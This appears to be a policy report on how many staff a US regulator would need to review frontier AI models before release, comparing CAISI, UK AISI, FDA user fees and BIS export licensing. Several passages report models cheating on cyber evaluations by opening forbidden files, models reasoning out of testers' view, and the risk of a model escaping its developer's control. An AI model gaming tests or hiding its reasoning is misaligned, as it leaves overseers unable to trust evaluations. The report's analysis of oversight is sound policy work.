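| Each new model, at Google's recent pace | 150 | Thirty from each of five developers |
| Each new model and each significant change to it | 500 | Ten approvals per model, or one every five weeks |
| Each foreign user's access | 100 million or more | Fable 5's reach, as Anthropic described it |

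Significant changes could include updates, new safeguards and fine-tuned variants, which are versions a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. If customers' own fine-tuned variants also counted, the total could reach many thousands.

Safeguards are the hardest case. The June dispute over Fable 5 was about its safeguards, and a developer can make a model more dangerous by loosening them without changing its weights. A regulator that ignored such changes would miss an important risk. But if every change needed approval, a developer that discovered a weakness would have to wait for permission to fix it. Anthropic added its new filter about three weeks after launching Fable 5, so under that rule the model would have needed two approvals in its first month.

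A sensible compromise is to let developers tighten safeguards immediately and review only changes that loosen them. But some changes do both, such as a new filter that blocks more attacks of one kind and lets through more of another. The regulator would then have to rely on the developer's description of the change or run its own tests.

Future models may not have distinct versions. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball argues that the model is a poor unit for regulation, partly because developers may eventually update weights daily or continuously, and may give each user different weights. If five developers each updated one model daily, a regulator that approved every update would have 1,825 cases a year. To avoid that caseload, it would have to approve each developer's method of updating or set limits within which a model could change.

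Ball adds that a developer's internal use of a model matters, such as using it to build its successor. Reviews tied to public release would start too late to cover that use, however many reviewers the agency had.

### The work in one evaluation

Testers first need access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If the public version refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester learns something about its safeguards but not what an attacker could do after getting around them.

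The testers then give the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. The results depend heavily on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, so testers have to try several setups to find the model's best performance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says testers must also comb through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning. Scores can mislead, since the model may have reached a high one by brute force or received a low one because of a faulty question.

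A model may also cheat, for example by finding the answer in a file it was not supposed to open. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automated score is therefore not enough on its own, and someone has to check how the model got it.

Evaluators rarely publish how many people or days one evaluation takes, but dividing an organization's staff by the number of evaluations it completes in a year gives a rough estimate. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new positions and $16 million for CAISI. With this expansion, CAISI expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five by 2029 without it. The expansion would therefore add seven reports a year by 2029, at about five positions and $2.3 million per report.

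The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. It tested over 30 frontier systems in two years, according to a summary of its 2025 review on the reference site Longterm Wiki. That is about seven technical staff for each system tested per year. CAISI seems to do more with fewer people. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two and a half years after its predecessor began. If it has about 30 technical staff, that is roughly two for each evaluation completed per year.

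The first two ratios probably overstate the work in one review, because both organizations also do research and build new tests, and some CAISI evaluations never become public reports. CAISI's ratio may be low because its evaluations were narrower, or because it counted repeated tests of the same model separately. None of the three figures is for a full safety review with the power to stop a launch, in which reviewers would also have to examine the developer's evidence and justify a decision.

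### An illustrative staffing estimate

Suppose a regulator reviews 50 models a year, and each review occupies six people for 30 days. Thirty days is also the longest period of government access that the June executive order allows for. Little's law gives the number of reviews under way at once:

reviews in progress = 50 × 30 / 365 ≈ 4.1

At 70% utilization, which leaves some slack for leave and busy periods, the regulator would need:

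reviewers = 4.1 × 6 / 0.7 ≈ 35

Thirty-five people make almost six teams, so the regulator could usually handle four reviews with some capacity to spare. If launches came at random, more than six models would need a team at once about one-eighth of the time. Companies may also schedule launches to compete with one another, which would make busy periods worse.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

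| Assumption changed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| 20 reviews a year | 14 |
| 150 reviews a year | 106 |
| 500 reviews a year | 352 |
| 60 days per review | 70 |
| 12 people per review | 70 |
| 50% utilization | 49 |
| 90% utilization | 27 |

The number of reviews matters most because it is the most uncertain. Its plausible range of 20 to 500 changes the number of staff needed 25-fold, while doubling the length of a review or the size of the team only doubles it. Utilization has a small effect on the staff total but a large one on delays, so saving eight positions by running at 90% might not be worth the longer delays.

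The regulator could handle 500 cases with far fewer than 352 people if most cases needed only a brief check. Suppose 50 cases are new models that get the full review, and the other 450 are changes that each take two people three days to check. The full reviews would need about 35 reviewers and the brief checks about 11, for a total of 46. This works only if officials can tell which changes are minor, and the developer usually knows much more about that than they do.

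Licensing each foreign user would require far more reviewers. BIS processed about 174 applications per position in its licensing arm in 2023. At that rate, processing 100 million applications in a year would require about 575,000 employees, and new users would keep arriving in the meantime.

### Staff to build the tests

The 35 reviewers only run evaluations, so the regulator would also need people to design those evaluations. IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI includes $13.7 million a year for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. At IFP's average cost of $350,000 per technical employee, including overhead, that would pay for about 39 people. Another $24.6 million, enough for about 70 people, is for developing evaluations and standards. At the same ratio, 35 reviewers would need about 63 people to design their evaluations, bringing the total to nearly 100.

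IFP expects many tests to last for years before they need major updates, which would free some of these people to run evaluations. That seems optimistic for the most important tests. Once every new model passes a hacking test, the test no longer helps reviewers tell models apart, and they need a harder one.

CAISI's budget request implies five positions for each review, so 50 reviews would need 250 people. The total is therefore probably between 100 and 250. An agency of that size would not be huge by government standards, since BIS's licensing arm had 218 funded positions in fiscal 2024, but it would be much larger than today's CAISI.

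Buildings and computers add to the cost. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities. The federation estimates a setup cost of $155 million to $275 million, followed by an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million.

### CAISI's budget and staff

CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, the same as in the previous two years, and the rest comes from a federal technology fund, which lent CAISI $10 million spread evenly over two years. At $350,000 each, 35 reviewers would cost about $12 million, or four-fifths of the total. That would leave little money for building tests, writing standards and studying Chinese models, which the administration has also asked CAISI to do.

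In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory review of frontier models and argues that $15 million is too little to assess them reliably. The estimate above supports that conclusion, even with only 50 reviews a year.

The administration's budget request would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million in fiscal 2027. The additional staff would include five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offense, but NIST expects hiring delays to reduce first-year staffing by the equivalent of nine of the 34 positions. IFP estimates that a limited CAISI, which could run basic evaluations but would have to drop many secondary tasks, would cost $26 million, and a fully equipped one $84 million.

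Pay makes the positions hard to fill. The request budgets salaries of $143,913 to $169,279 for evaluation scientists. IFP assumes technical staff would average $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and thinks senior researchers would need more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector (as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted CAISI to recruit people for temporary "tours of duty".

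CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Axios reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

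In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then, the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Their departure would be a large loss for an office with a few dozen technical staff, though working closer to the president might give their findings more influence.

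Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments in June. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, confirmed in November that CAISI was still not publishing. Unless that policy changes, the target of eight reports in 2027 will be a poor measure of its capacity.

### The British institute and the EU AI Office

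Britain spends £66 million a year on UK AISI, according to the institute, which also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. Transformer calculates that the £66 million is almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan, and that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. UK AISI is about the size that 50 reviews a year would require on the lower estimate, but it tested only about 15 systems a year in its first two years, when it was still growing and spent much of its effort on research.

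The additional money seems to have produced results. According to Transformer, when OpenAI and Anthropic described the testing of GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. This is not conclusive, because CAISI may report its findings privately and does some of its testing in classified settings.

The two institutes could save effort by sharing evaluations, as they did for Kimi K3. But Britain's institute cannot block a release, and it depends on companies being willing to give it access. If the US government relied on the British institute's results to license American models, British officials would have some influence over when those models reached the market.

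European law does not require the EU AI Office to approve each general-purpose model before launch, so the office can choose which companies to investigate. A surge in releases would therefore not automatically create a queue, though the office still needs experts who can challenge a developer's evidence. Its powers to inspect and fine developers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to veda.ng, a personal website that compares these bodies.

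Other countries would struggle to supply reviewers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling AI deployment. A country can set up an AI office fairly quickly, but it takes longer to build a team that can test a frontier model.

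### Few developers but scarce experts

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government could run the assessments itself, and might do so faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. The staffing estimate mostly supports this. The US government could afford even 250 people, and a reviewer who worked with the same developer repeatedly would not have to learn its systems from scratch each time.

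Even a few developers can generate many reviews, though. Google's releases this fall show how quickly one company can add to the queue. Khan's argument is strongest if each approval covers a model and its routine updates, and weakest if the regulator must approve every change.

Ball thinks the main limit is expertise. He argues that auditors of frontier developers need exceptional technical skill, and that government pay, hiring rules and slow purchasing of computing power make such people hard to attract. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment. So government can attract some very good people, but that doesn't show it could find 100 of them.

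A small shortage of specialists can hold up the entire process. Suppose each of the 50 reviews needs ten working days from an expert in biological weapons, or 500 days a year. Three experts who each work 225 days can supply 675 days, so they are busy 74% of the time. If one of them leaves for an AI company, the other two can supply only 450 days. The backlog then keeps growing by 50 days of work a year, although the regulator still has 34 of its 35 reviewers.

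Ball's view therefore seems more accurate for the next few years. Congress could fund 100 positions in a single budget, but it can't quickly increase the number of people who understand both frontier models and biological weapons. Khan is right that the total is manageable, as long as the regulator has several people in each essential specialty and can keep them.

### What reviewers can find in 30 days

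Six people working for 30 days can do about 1,000 hours of work. Testers spent several times as long on Fable 5's safeguards alone and still missed the weakness that Amazon's researchers found. A 1,000-hour review that also had to measure the model's capabilities would probably have missed it too.

Computing power also limits what reviewers can test. A model may fail at a hacking task on a small budget and succeed when it can make more attempts or work for longer. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests may understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI sets aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $6 million a year. If CAISI spent all of that on testing 50 models, it would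 have about $110,000 for each, far less than a foreign intelligence service could spend on a single attack.

Each review could also take longer, even if the number of models does not rise. In December 2026, the British institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Testers who rely on that reasoning to detect cheating or understand a failure will have less evidence, and may need more experiments to reach the same conclusion.

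For some risks, more time would not help much because testers do not yet have agreed methods. Khan lists two such risks, a model escaping its developer's control and AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. A regulator could assign 20 people to study either one for three months and still not know what result should stop a launch.

A 30-day review is still worthwhile for more limited questions. Reviewers can check whether a model performs much better than its predecessor on established tests, whether known attacks defeat its safeguards, and whether the developer's evidence is sound. These checks could catch a serious mistake before hundreds of millions of people gain access. They cannot prove that a model has no dangerous ability, and a license should not imply that they can.

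A longer review would find more. But if each six-person team worked for the 90 days in the early draft of the June order, the regulator would need 106 reviewers instead of 35, and developers would lose about half of the six months assumed earlier for recovering much of a model's cost.

Some of that extra effort would probably be better spent after release. If one person followed each of the 50 models for its first six months, about 25 people would be doing this work at any time. That would raise the total from 35 to about 60, not counting the people who build the tests.

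## Giving the regulator more capacity: fees, hiring, deadlines and software

A reviewing agency of 100 to 250 people would be small by federal standards, so the shortage of AI reviewers is partly a choice about funding. Congress faced a similar choice over new drugs in 1992 and made drug companies pay for faster reviews.

### User fees at the drug regulator

In the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long backlogs, and companies could not predict when it would decide on a drug, according to American Action Forum's *Primer*. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to meet performance goals, such as finishing reviews within a set time. The authority to charge fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency and the industry negotiate new goals.

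Congress meant the fees to supplement tax money. The FDA can collect them only if its ordinary funding for reviews stays above a floor that rises with inflation. Fees still became the prescription drug program's main source of money, rising from 7% of its costs in fiscal 1993 to 75% in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024).

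Reviews did get faster. *PDUFA at a Glance*, a primer from the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, credits the fees with helping to halve the time for both standard and priority reviews. Law360's *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues on Upcoming Reforms* (2026) attributes part of the improvement to extra staff. But the FDA got the money, the people and the deadlines together, so we can't tell from its record what the money alone would have done.

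Faster reviews might also be worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) and found that approvals bunched in the weeks before deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed the data.

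Another 2008 paper, by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn cost at most 56,000. Both papers could be right, since a program can do more good than harm and still produce some hurried approvals. The same calculation would be much harder for AI, because a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas an attacker can use a model to harm people who have never used it.

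The main objection to user fees is that a regulator may go easy on the companies that fund it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics worry about the impartiality of the FDA's scientists. It also reports that Congress has generally accepted the terms the agency and the industry negotiated without changing them. The companies therefore have a lot of influence over the FDA's priorities, even if no individual reviewer favors them.

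The negotiations also cover staffing. At a February 2026 meeting, representatives of the industry that pays the fees asked why the FDA had spent more fee money on payroll in fiscal 2025, a year in which it cut staff (Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*). The cuts suggest that fees do not protect a regulator from losing people when an administration wants to shrink it.

### Charging a handful of AI developers

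AI developers could easily afford their own reviews. The Institute for Progress put the cost of a fully equipped CAISI at $84 million a year, or about $1.7 million per review if it did 50 reviews a year. The FDA charged much more, $4.3 million, for an application with clinical data in fiscal 2025, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. If five developers split CAISI's cost equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on AI oversight, defines a "very large" developer partly by AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. For a company at that minimum, $17 million is about 0.5% of a year's AI spending.

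The regulator's dependence on a few payers is a bigger problem than cost. The FDA collects fees from a whole industry, but if five AI developers paid equal fees, each would supply a fifth of the regulator's fee income. If one of them merged with a rival or stopped building frontier models, the agency might have to lay off reviewers. The five could also easily agree on what to ask for when the fee program was next renewed.

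A fee for each review would also make the agency's income rise and fall with the number of releases, and a developer could save money by calling a new model a minor update. The FDA now raises most of its drug fees from annual charges, which are steadier. For AI, Congress could charge developers an annual levy whether or not they had a model under review, and set the amount by a formula in law instead of leaving it to negotiation. It could also exempt small companies, as the drug law does in some cases. Congress would still need to fund the agency from taxes at first, because reviewers have to be in place before the reviews begin.

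### What BIS has asked for

BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Congress gave it $235 million for 2026 (Torres, 2026, in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Most of the increase would go to enforcement.

| Part of the request | Increase | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | $179 million and 370 positions | Agents, support staff and officers abroad |
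| Tariff investigations | $20 million | National-security investigations of imports |
| Engineers in the licensing arm | $11.7 million and 38 positions | Technical work for enforcement cases |

The enforcement budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million. The engineers would make "licensing determinations", which Kessler told Congress form the basis for enforcement actions. They would also testify in criminal cases. *More Guards, No Guides*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, concludes that the request focuses almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support.

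For AI chips, this may be the right priority. The riskiest claims in an application concern what the buyer will do after delivery, and inspectors can check those better than licensing officers can. BIS wants to increase its enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. If 25 officials did all the overseas checks in fiscal 2025, they averaged about 65 checks each. At that rate, 40 more officials could do another 2,600 a year.

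Commerce Secretary Lutnick also argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But licensing officers bring in no fines, so by this reasoning they look like a pure cost, even when a prompt decision is worth millions to an exporter.

Clearing the license backlog would be cheap by comparison. By the earlier estimate, BIS received about 34,600 applications in 2025 and processed about 174 per person. To keep up, it would need 199 people, 24 more than the 175 or so who remained. Another 23 could clear the 4,000 cases added to the backlog that year in a further year. At about $308,000 per position, the average for the proposed engineers, all 47 would cost $14.5 million. If Congress still funds all 218 positions in the licensing arm,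 BIS could make most of these hires by filling vacancies.

This estimate assumes that new officers work as fast as experienced ones and that a lack of staff caused the backlog. BIS has done little to test the second assumption. GAO found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and works out its staffing needs each year as part of its budget request. Congress also doesn't have to fund more staff. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $303 million, and BIS got $68 million less.

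Some members of Congress doubt that money is the main problem. At the July hearing, Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement. S&P Global, citing CSIS, reported that BIS had added nobody to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Hiring more agents would not change this, because they can only enforce restrictions that BIS has already imposed.

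The export control statute forbids BIS to charge for license applications, so Congress would have to change the law before BIS could charge a fee. With about 34,600 applications a year, a fee of about $420 each would pay for the 47 officers. Dependence on fee payers would be less of a worry here, because thousands of exporters would share the cost.

### Hiring and keeping reviewers

Ordinary federal pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could work at a frontier developer. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law proposes giving CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the government's semiconductor program, so it could recruit quickly and pay competitively. Khan replies that such powers speed up hiring but do not close the pay gap with industry.

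A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024, which never passed, went further. It would have set up a Commerce Department office to review frontier models and let the office hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules, at whatever pay it chose. Those 50 hires would cover the 35 reviewers in the earlier estimate, but not also the 63 people who design their tests.

The 2024 bill also required other agencies to lend staff to the office for at least a year. Secondments suit AI review because government already employs specialists in nuclear and biological weapons, many with security clearances. They know what would help an attacker, even if they have never tested a model. But the lending agency has to do without its expert, and the borrowed reviewer may leave just as they become useful.

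An agency needs more reviewers when they stay only briefly, because each new one must be trained. Suppose a reviewer needs six months of training before doing a full share of the work. Someone who stays two years is fully productive for three-quarters of that time, and someone who stays one year for only half. An agency that needs 35 fully productive reviewers would have to employ 47 on two-year terms or 70 on one-year terms. Experienced reviewers would also spend some of their time training new ones, so a hiring drive could lengthen the queue before shortening it.

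Many of the best candidates will come from the companies under review and may hope to return. Khan considers this nearly unavoidable and calls for recusal rules and waiting periods before people move between the agency and industry. Recusal is easier to manage in a large team than among a few specialists. If two of the agency's three biological weapons experts used to work for the same developer, only the third could review its models. Long waiting periods also deter recruits, who would give up years of industry pay on top of the salary cut.

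### What happens when the agency is late

Congress can also set a deadline, but its effect depends on what happens when the agency misses it.

| If the agency is late | Incentive for the agency | Incentive for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant may go ahead | Finish in time, or object early if it has the power | File when reviewers are busy and answer questions slowly |
| The application fails | Little reason to hurry; it can refuse by doing nothing | File early and completely, and prepare to appeal |
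| Nothing happens | Leave hard cases open | Wait or lobby, with no decision to appeal |

The OpenAI proposal described earlier uses approval by default. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could "deploy without penalty". CAISI could not block a model in any case, so the rule would only end the developer's wait. OpenAI would also delay the whole requirement until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

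The strongest argument for this rule is that officials could not keep a product off the market through neglect. But Khan points out that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". In the earlier estimate, the six teams would have more than six models to handle at once about an eighth of the time, and developers could make that more common by launching models simultaneously. CAISI's capacity could also shrink after the requirement took effect. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. That would help during a temporary rush, but an agency that was always understaffed would use every extension and then face the same choice.

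Congress does not seem to have taken up OpenAI's rule. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, as a package of transparency rules, audits, incident reports and an emergency power. The 2024 Senate bill came closer to OpenAI's rule by giving officials 90 days to review a model and the power to ban it. Developers had to hold back only models that officials had banned, so a missed deadline would apparently have left them free to release. Under such a rule, officials who are still unsure on day 89 have a reason to ban the model and sort out the details in a second review.

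Refusal by default is the safest rule when a mistake is irreversible. A 2025 Senate bill comes close. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without complying with an Energy Department evaluation program. If the department fell behind, the model would presumably stay off the market. But an official who disliked a developer could also block its product without giving a reason.

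BIS faces almost no consequences for missing export licensing deadlines. Besides the 90-day limit, the export control statute says that BIS should generally process applications within 30 days, but its average in 2025 was 62 days. The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act would add little pressure. It says only that the Secretary of Commerce "should" make licensing decisions within 90 days, although House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats announced that it "directs BIS to make licensing decisions within 90 days". If there were no decision at 120 days, the Secretary would have to tell the exporter why, but the exporter still could not ship.

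The bill's reporting requirements are more useful. BIS would have to tell Congress every quarter how many applications had been open for at least 90 days and why, and GAO would audit the process and look for bottlenecks. That could show how much of the delay comes from a lack of staff and how much from policy holds. The bill authorizes no money for reviewers. Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced it on April 15, 2026, and the House referred it to the Foreign Affairs Committee (U.S. House of Representatives).

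The FDA's review goals put the pressure on the agency instead. A late review does not put the drug on the market, but repeatedly missing the goals would weaken the FDA's position when its fees come up for renewal. Its current authority to collect the fees ends on September 30, 2027, and in August 2026 the agency published proposed terms for the next five years, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

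For AI models, the best default probably depends on whether the developer can undo the release. If CAISI misses its deadline for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, letting the model launch under temporary conditions may be acceptable. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to wait for CAISI's decision.

### What software can take over

Software suits the parts of a license review that compare one record with another. It can check that an application is complete, match names against lists of restricted parties and compare a chip's performance with the legal limits. It could also keep the running totals that the January chip rule requires and show a reviewer every earlier application that named the same intermediary.

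Saving a little work on each case can shorten waits a lot in a busy office. In the simple queue model used earlier, an office at 90% utilization has an average wait of 9 times the service time. If software saved a tenth of the work on each case, utilization would fall to 81% and the average wait would fall to just under 4 times the original service time.

There is little evidence from real licensing offices on whether software helps. Britain's new computer system had better figures than the old one in 2025, but the two measure time differently and may have handled different cases, so the software may not be the reason for the difference. No results are public for the program that reportedly speeds up the BIS Under Secretary's own checks.

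The FDA has gone further with generative AI. In June 2025 it introduced Elsa, which helps staff read and summarize documents. The next month, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. Checking every summary against the original reduces the time Elsa saves, but reviewers who stop checking may approve a product based on false evidence.

OpenAI suggests using AI in assessments of frontier models too. AI could run routine tests and search thousands of pages of a model's output for signs of cheating, which would save the scarcest reviewers time. But the agency would probably buy its best tools from the companies it reviews, and it would need to check that a developer's model did not overlook faults in its own successor. Applicants could also use AI to write longer applications, which would give reviewers more to read.

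### Delays that money cannot cure

More money would not end policy holds or disputes between departments, and it cannot make a foreign government admit an inspector. Some tests also take a fixed time. Observing how an AI agent behaves over two weeks of continuous work takes two weeks, however many reviewers there are.

Mark and Scher warned that legal procedure takes time too. They argue that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval of AI models. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain their decision. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its first set of rules. A developer releasing models at Google's fall 2026 rate could launch about 15 in that time. Congress could shorten the procedure, but companies would then have less protection against arbitrary rules.

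New reviewers may also have to wait for access to the information they need. Khan notes that CAISI would need security clearances and new channels to receive classified information about cyber and biological threats from other agencies. Money can pay for a secure computer room, but those agencies still have to agree to share the information.

The wait for better science is the hardest delay to shorten. Testers cannot yet measure some risks, such as AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. Khan argues that a duty to monitor these risks cannot bind anyone until a method for measuring them exists. A larger budget would pay for more research, but Congress can't guarantee that researchers will find a working method by a given date.

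## General licenses: standing permission instead of individual approval

A regulator can also shorten its queue by requiring fewer applications. Under a general license, a company that meets published conditions can go ahead without waiting for approval, so a shortage of reviewers does not delay it. The regulator has to check afterward whether the company met the conditions.

### How an exporter uses a license exception

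In January 2026, BIS made some crop-spraying drones eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception for sales to trusted countries, according to Miller & Chevalier. To use the exception, the manufacturer identifies its drone's export category, checks that the exception covers that category, the destination and the buyer, and gets a signed statement from the buyer before shipping.

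The manufacturer must keep its records for five years in case BIS asks for them. About 100,000 US businesses have this duty, and each record takes between a few seconds and a minute (PolicyRisk, *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans*, 2026). Some exceptions also require reports to BIS.

An exporter that classifies its own product avoids waiting months for BIS to do it, but it can get the classification wrong. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, moved some assembly to South Korea and treated the finished machines as foreign-made. BIS said the company's compliance staff had used the wrong legal test. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales. Stricter licensing might not have prevented the mistake, because a company that thinks it needs no license does not apply for one.

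Most breaches bring much smaller penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that in fiscal 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and imposed $108 million in civil penalties across 53 cases. It also issued 29 denial orders, which remove export privileges, against people and companies with criminal convictions.

Validated end user status is a standing permission held by the buyer. BIS vets the buyer once, and exporters can then send it the listed items without a license for each shipment. This suits a factory that needs thousands of similar parts a year from several suppliers.

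Britain has both individual and general licences, and also a type in between. The figures come from the Export Control Joint Unit.

| British licence | What it covers | 2025 | Yearly average, 2008–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard individual | Set quantities of named items for a named recipient | 10,416 issued | 12,405 |
| Open individual | One exporter's repeated shipments to named destinations, usually in any quantity | 247 issued | 295 |
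| Open general | Shipments by any registered exporter that meets published terms | 1,590 registrations | 1,438 |

British exporters registered for open general licences 11% more often in 2025 than in an average year, while the UK's export control unit issued 16% fewer individual licences. These counts don't show how much trade moves under each type, because one registration can cover many shipments. The stated value of individual licences fell from £143 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, but it isn't a reliable measure of trade either, because the unit warns that some exporters ask for far more than they expect to ship. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's report for fiscal 2025 gives no figure for trade under license exceptions.

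A broad permission can also take longer to grant. In 2025, British officials closed 55% of the applications for open individual licences on their old computer system within 60 working days, compared with 72% of those for standard licences. The extra time is worthwhile if one open licence replaces dozens of standard ones.

### Do high approval rates show that reviews are unnecessary?

BIS approved 85% of the applications it processed in fiscal 2023, according to the Bloomberg article in Transport Topics. That is about 32,000 approvals, and in many of those cases the review probably only delayed delivery.

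If BIS had covered half of these sales with license exceptions, it would have received about 16,000 (42%) fewer applications. In the simple queue model used earlier, an office at 90% utilization would drop to 52%, and its average wait would fall from nine times the service time to about one. The real gain would be smaller, because the sales easiest to exempt are also the quickest to review.

But officials can change a sale without refusing it. They approved only about a sixth of the chips that Nvidia applied to sell Tencent, and they often attach conditions to a license. An approval rate counts these cases the same as licenses granted exactly as requested.

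Applications also show BIS who is buying, through which intermediaries and for what stated purpose, and officials can use this information when they review other exporters' sales. An exporter using a general license provides only the information that the license's conditions require.

The approval rate also leaves out sales that companies never propose. BIS and export lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2024) that most companies do not apply if they expect a denial. This deters some dangerous sales, but also harmless ones. In the CSIS survey, 20% of respondents were restructuring their business to avoid certain controlled categories, and several had given up some opportunities because licensing had become too unpredictable.

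Some evidence suggests that officials followed the rules when they approved sales. The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of the 17,801 licenses that BIS approved for exports to China from October 2017 to September 2022 and found none that broke the regulations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*). If the sample was random, up to about 4% of the approvals, or 700 licenses, could still have broken them. The result also doesn't show that the regulations were strict enough.

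The overall approval rate is therefore a poor guide to which reviews BIS could drop. A general license makes most sense for sales that officials almost always approve with the same conditions, and where a mistake would do limited harm. Rifle parts for an allied police force might qualify, but a shipment of 75,000 AI chips to a Chinese company would not, even if BIS approved every such application. For routine sales that still need an individual license, CSIS suggests the smaller change of letting career staff decide more cases without senior officials.

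### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its most complete design for standing permission to buy AI chips in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world but let most low-risk buyers avoid individual review. The rule set limits in units of total processing performance (BIS, 2025). The table converts these limits into numbers of high-end chips using a ratio from the law firm Perkins Coie, whose *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 chips.

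| Buyer | Permission | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in the US or one of 18 allies, for use there | License exception | None |
| Buyer elsewhere, except in or from China and other arms-embargoed countries | Low-volume license exception | 1,700 chips a year |
| Data center operator based in the US or one of the 18 allies | Universal validated end user | Shares of the operator's total computing power |
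| Data center operator in most other countries | National validated end user, one approval per country | 40,000 chips at first, rising to 320,000 by 2027 |
| Other buyers in the middle group of countries | Individual license, normally approved until the country reaches its cap | 50,000 chips per country, 2025–2027 |
| Buyers in or from China and other arms-embargoed countries | Individual license, normally denied | – |

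Allied buyers had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies outside the group without permission. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was getting about 16,000 chips or more, so BIS might never have heard about sales of fewer chips.

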